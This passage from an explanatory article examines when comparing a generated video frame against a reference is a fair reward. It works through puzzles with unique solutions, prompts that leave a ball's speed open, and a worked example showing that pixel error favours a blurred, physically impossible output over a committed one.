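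In these puzzles, a mismatch is a real error if the solution is unique. A maze with a loop has more than one valid path, and a Sudoku with too few given digits has several solutions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks with a single correct picture. For Sudoku, a program could also read the digits and check each row, column and block. It would accept every valid solution without a reference, but it would depend on reading the digits correctly.

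### When several outcomes are correct

Whether a reference is the only right outcome depends on both the task and the information the model receives. Rädsch and colleagues say a good prompt should work like an exam question, so that a person who sees it with the first frame can predict the result with high confidence. A single frame does not show how fast a ball is rolling, so a prompt that omits the speed leaves many physically possible continuations. Treating a mismatch with the reference as an error is more reasonable when the input determines more of the outcome.

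When the input does not determine the outcome, the reward can also reduce variety, as preference scorers do. If similar balls in the training videos usually roll left, the reward favours rolling left every time.

Pixel error can favour a physically impossible picture. Suppose a white ball on a black background is equally likely to end up on the left or the right, and covers 100 pixels in either place. A model that picks one side gets no pixels wrong half the time and 200 wrong the other half, so its total squared error averages 100. A model that shows a half-transparent ball on both sides has a squared error of 0.25 at each of 200 pixels, which totals 50. An overlap score does not create this incentive, because picking one side and showing movement on both have the same expected score of 0.5. It may therefore be an advantage that pixel error has little influence on the reward used by Hu and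 colleagues.

A developer could reject fewer correct videos by scoring each output against several recordings and keeping the best score. The recordings would have to vary whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the speed of the ball, because repeated takes of the same experiment show only small random differences.
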